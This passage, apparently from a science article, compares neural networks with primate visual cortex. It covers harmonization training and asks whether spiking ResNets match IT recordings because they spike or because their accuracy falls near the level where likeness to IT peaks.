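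The finding suggests that better AI will not automatically produce better brain models, but it does not show that adding biological features would solve the problem. Linsley and colleagues improved their networks with a method they call harmonization, which trains a network to rely on the regions that people marked while it learns to classify. The harmonized networks predicted IT better and responded to adversarial images more as people do. They were ordinary networks, including transformers, with no spikes and no local learning. The researchers doubt that hand-built recurrent designs will scale and suggest training on moving, lifelike scenes instead, though they allow that some features, such as cortical maps and neural noise, may have to be built in.

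Likeness to IT peaks near 70% accuracy, which also complicates the case for spikes. Wei Fang and colleagues, who introduced SEW ResNet in 2021, reported ImageNet accuracies of about 63% for 18 layers and 69% for 152, while ordinary ResNets of those depths reach about 70% and 78%. Huang and colleagues therefore compared networks matched in depth but not in accuracy. The spiking networks were just below the level where likeness to IT peaks, and the ordinary ones were at or beyond it. Some of the spiking networks' 6.6% advantage could come from that difference. This is unproven, because the peak describes the best models on one set of monkey recordings, and the spiking networks' lead was clearest in mice. Training ordinary ResNets only to the spiking networks' accuracy would show how much of the lead comes from spiking.
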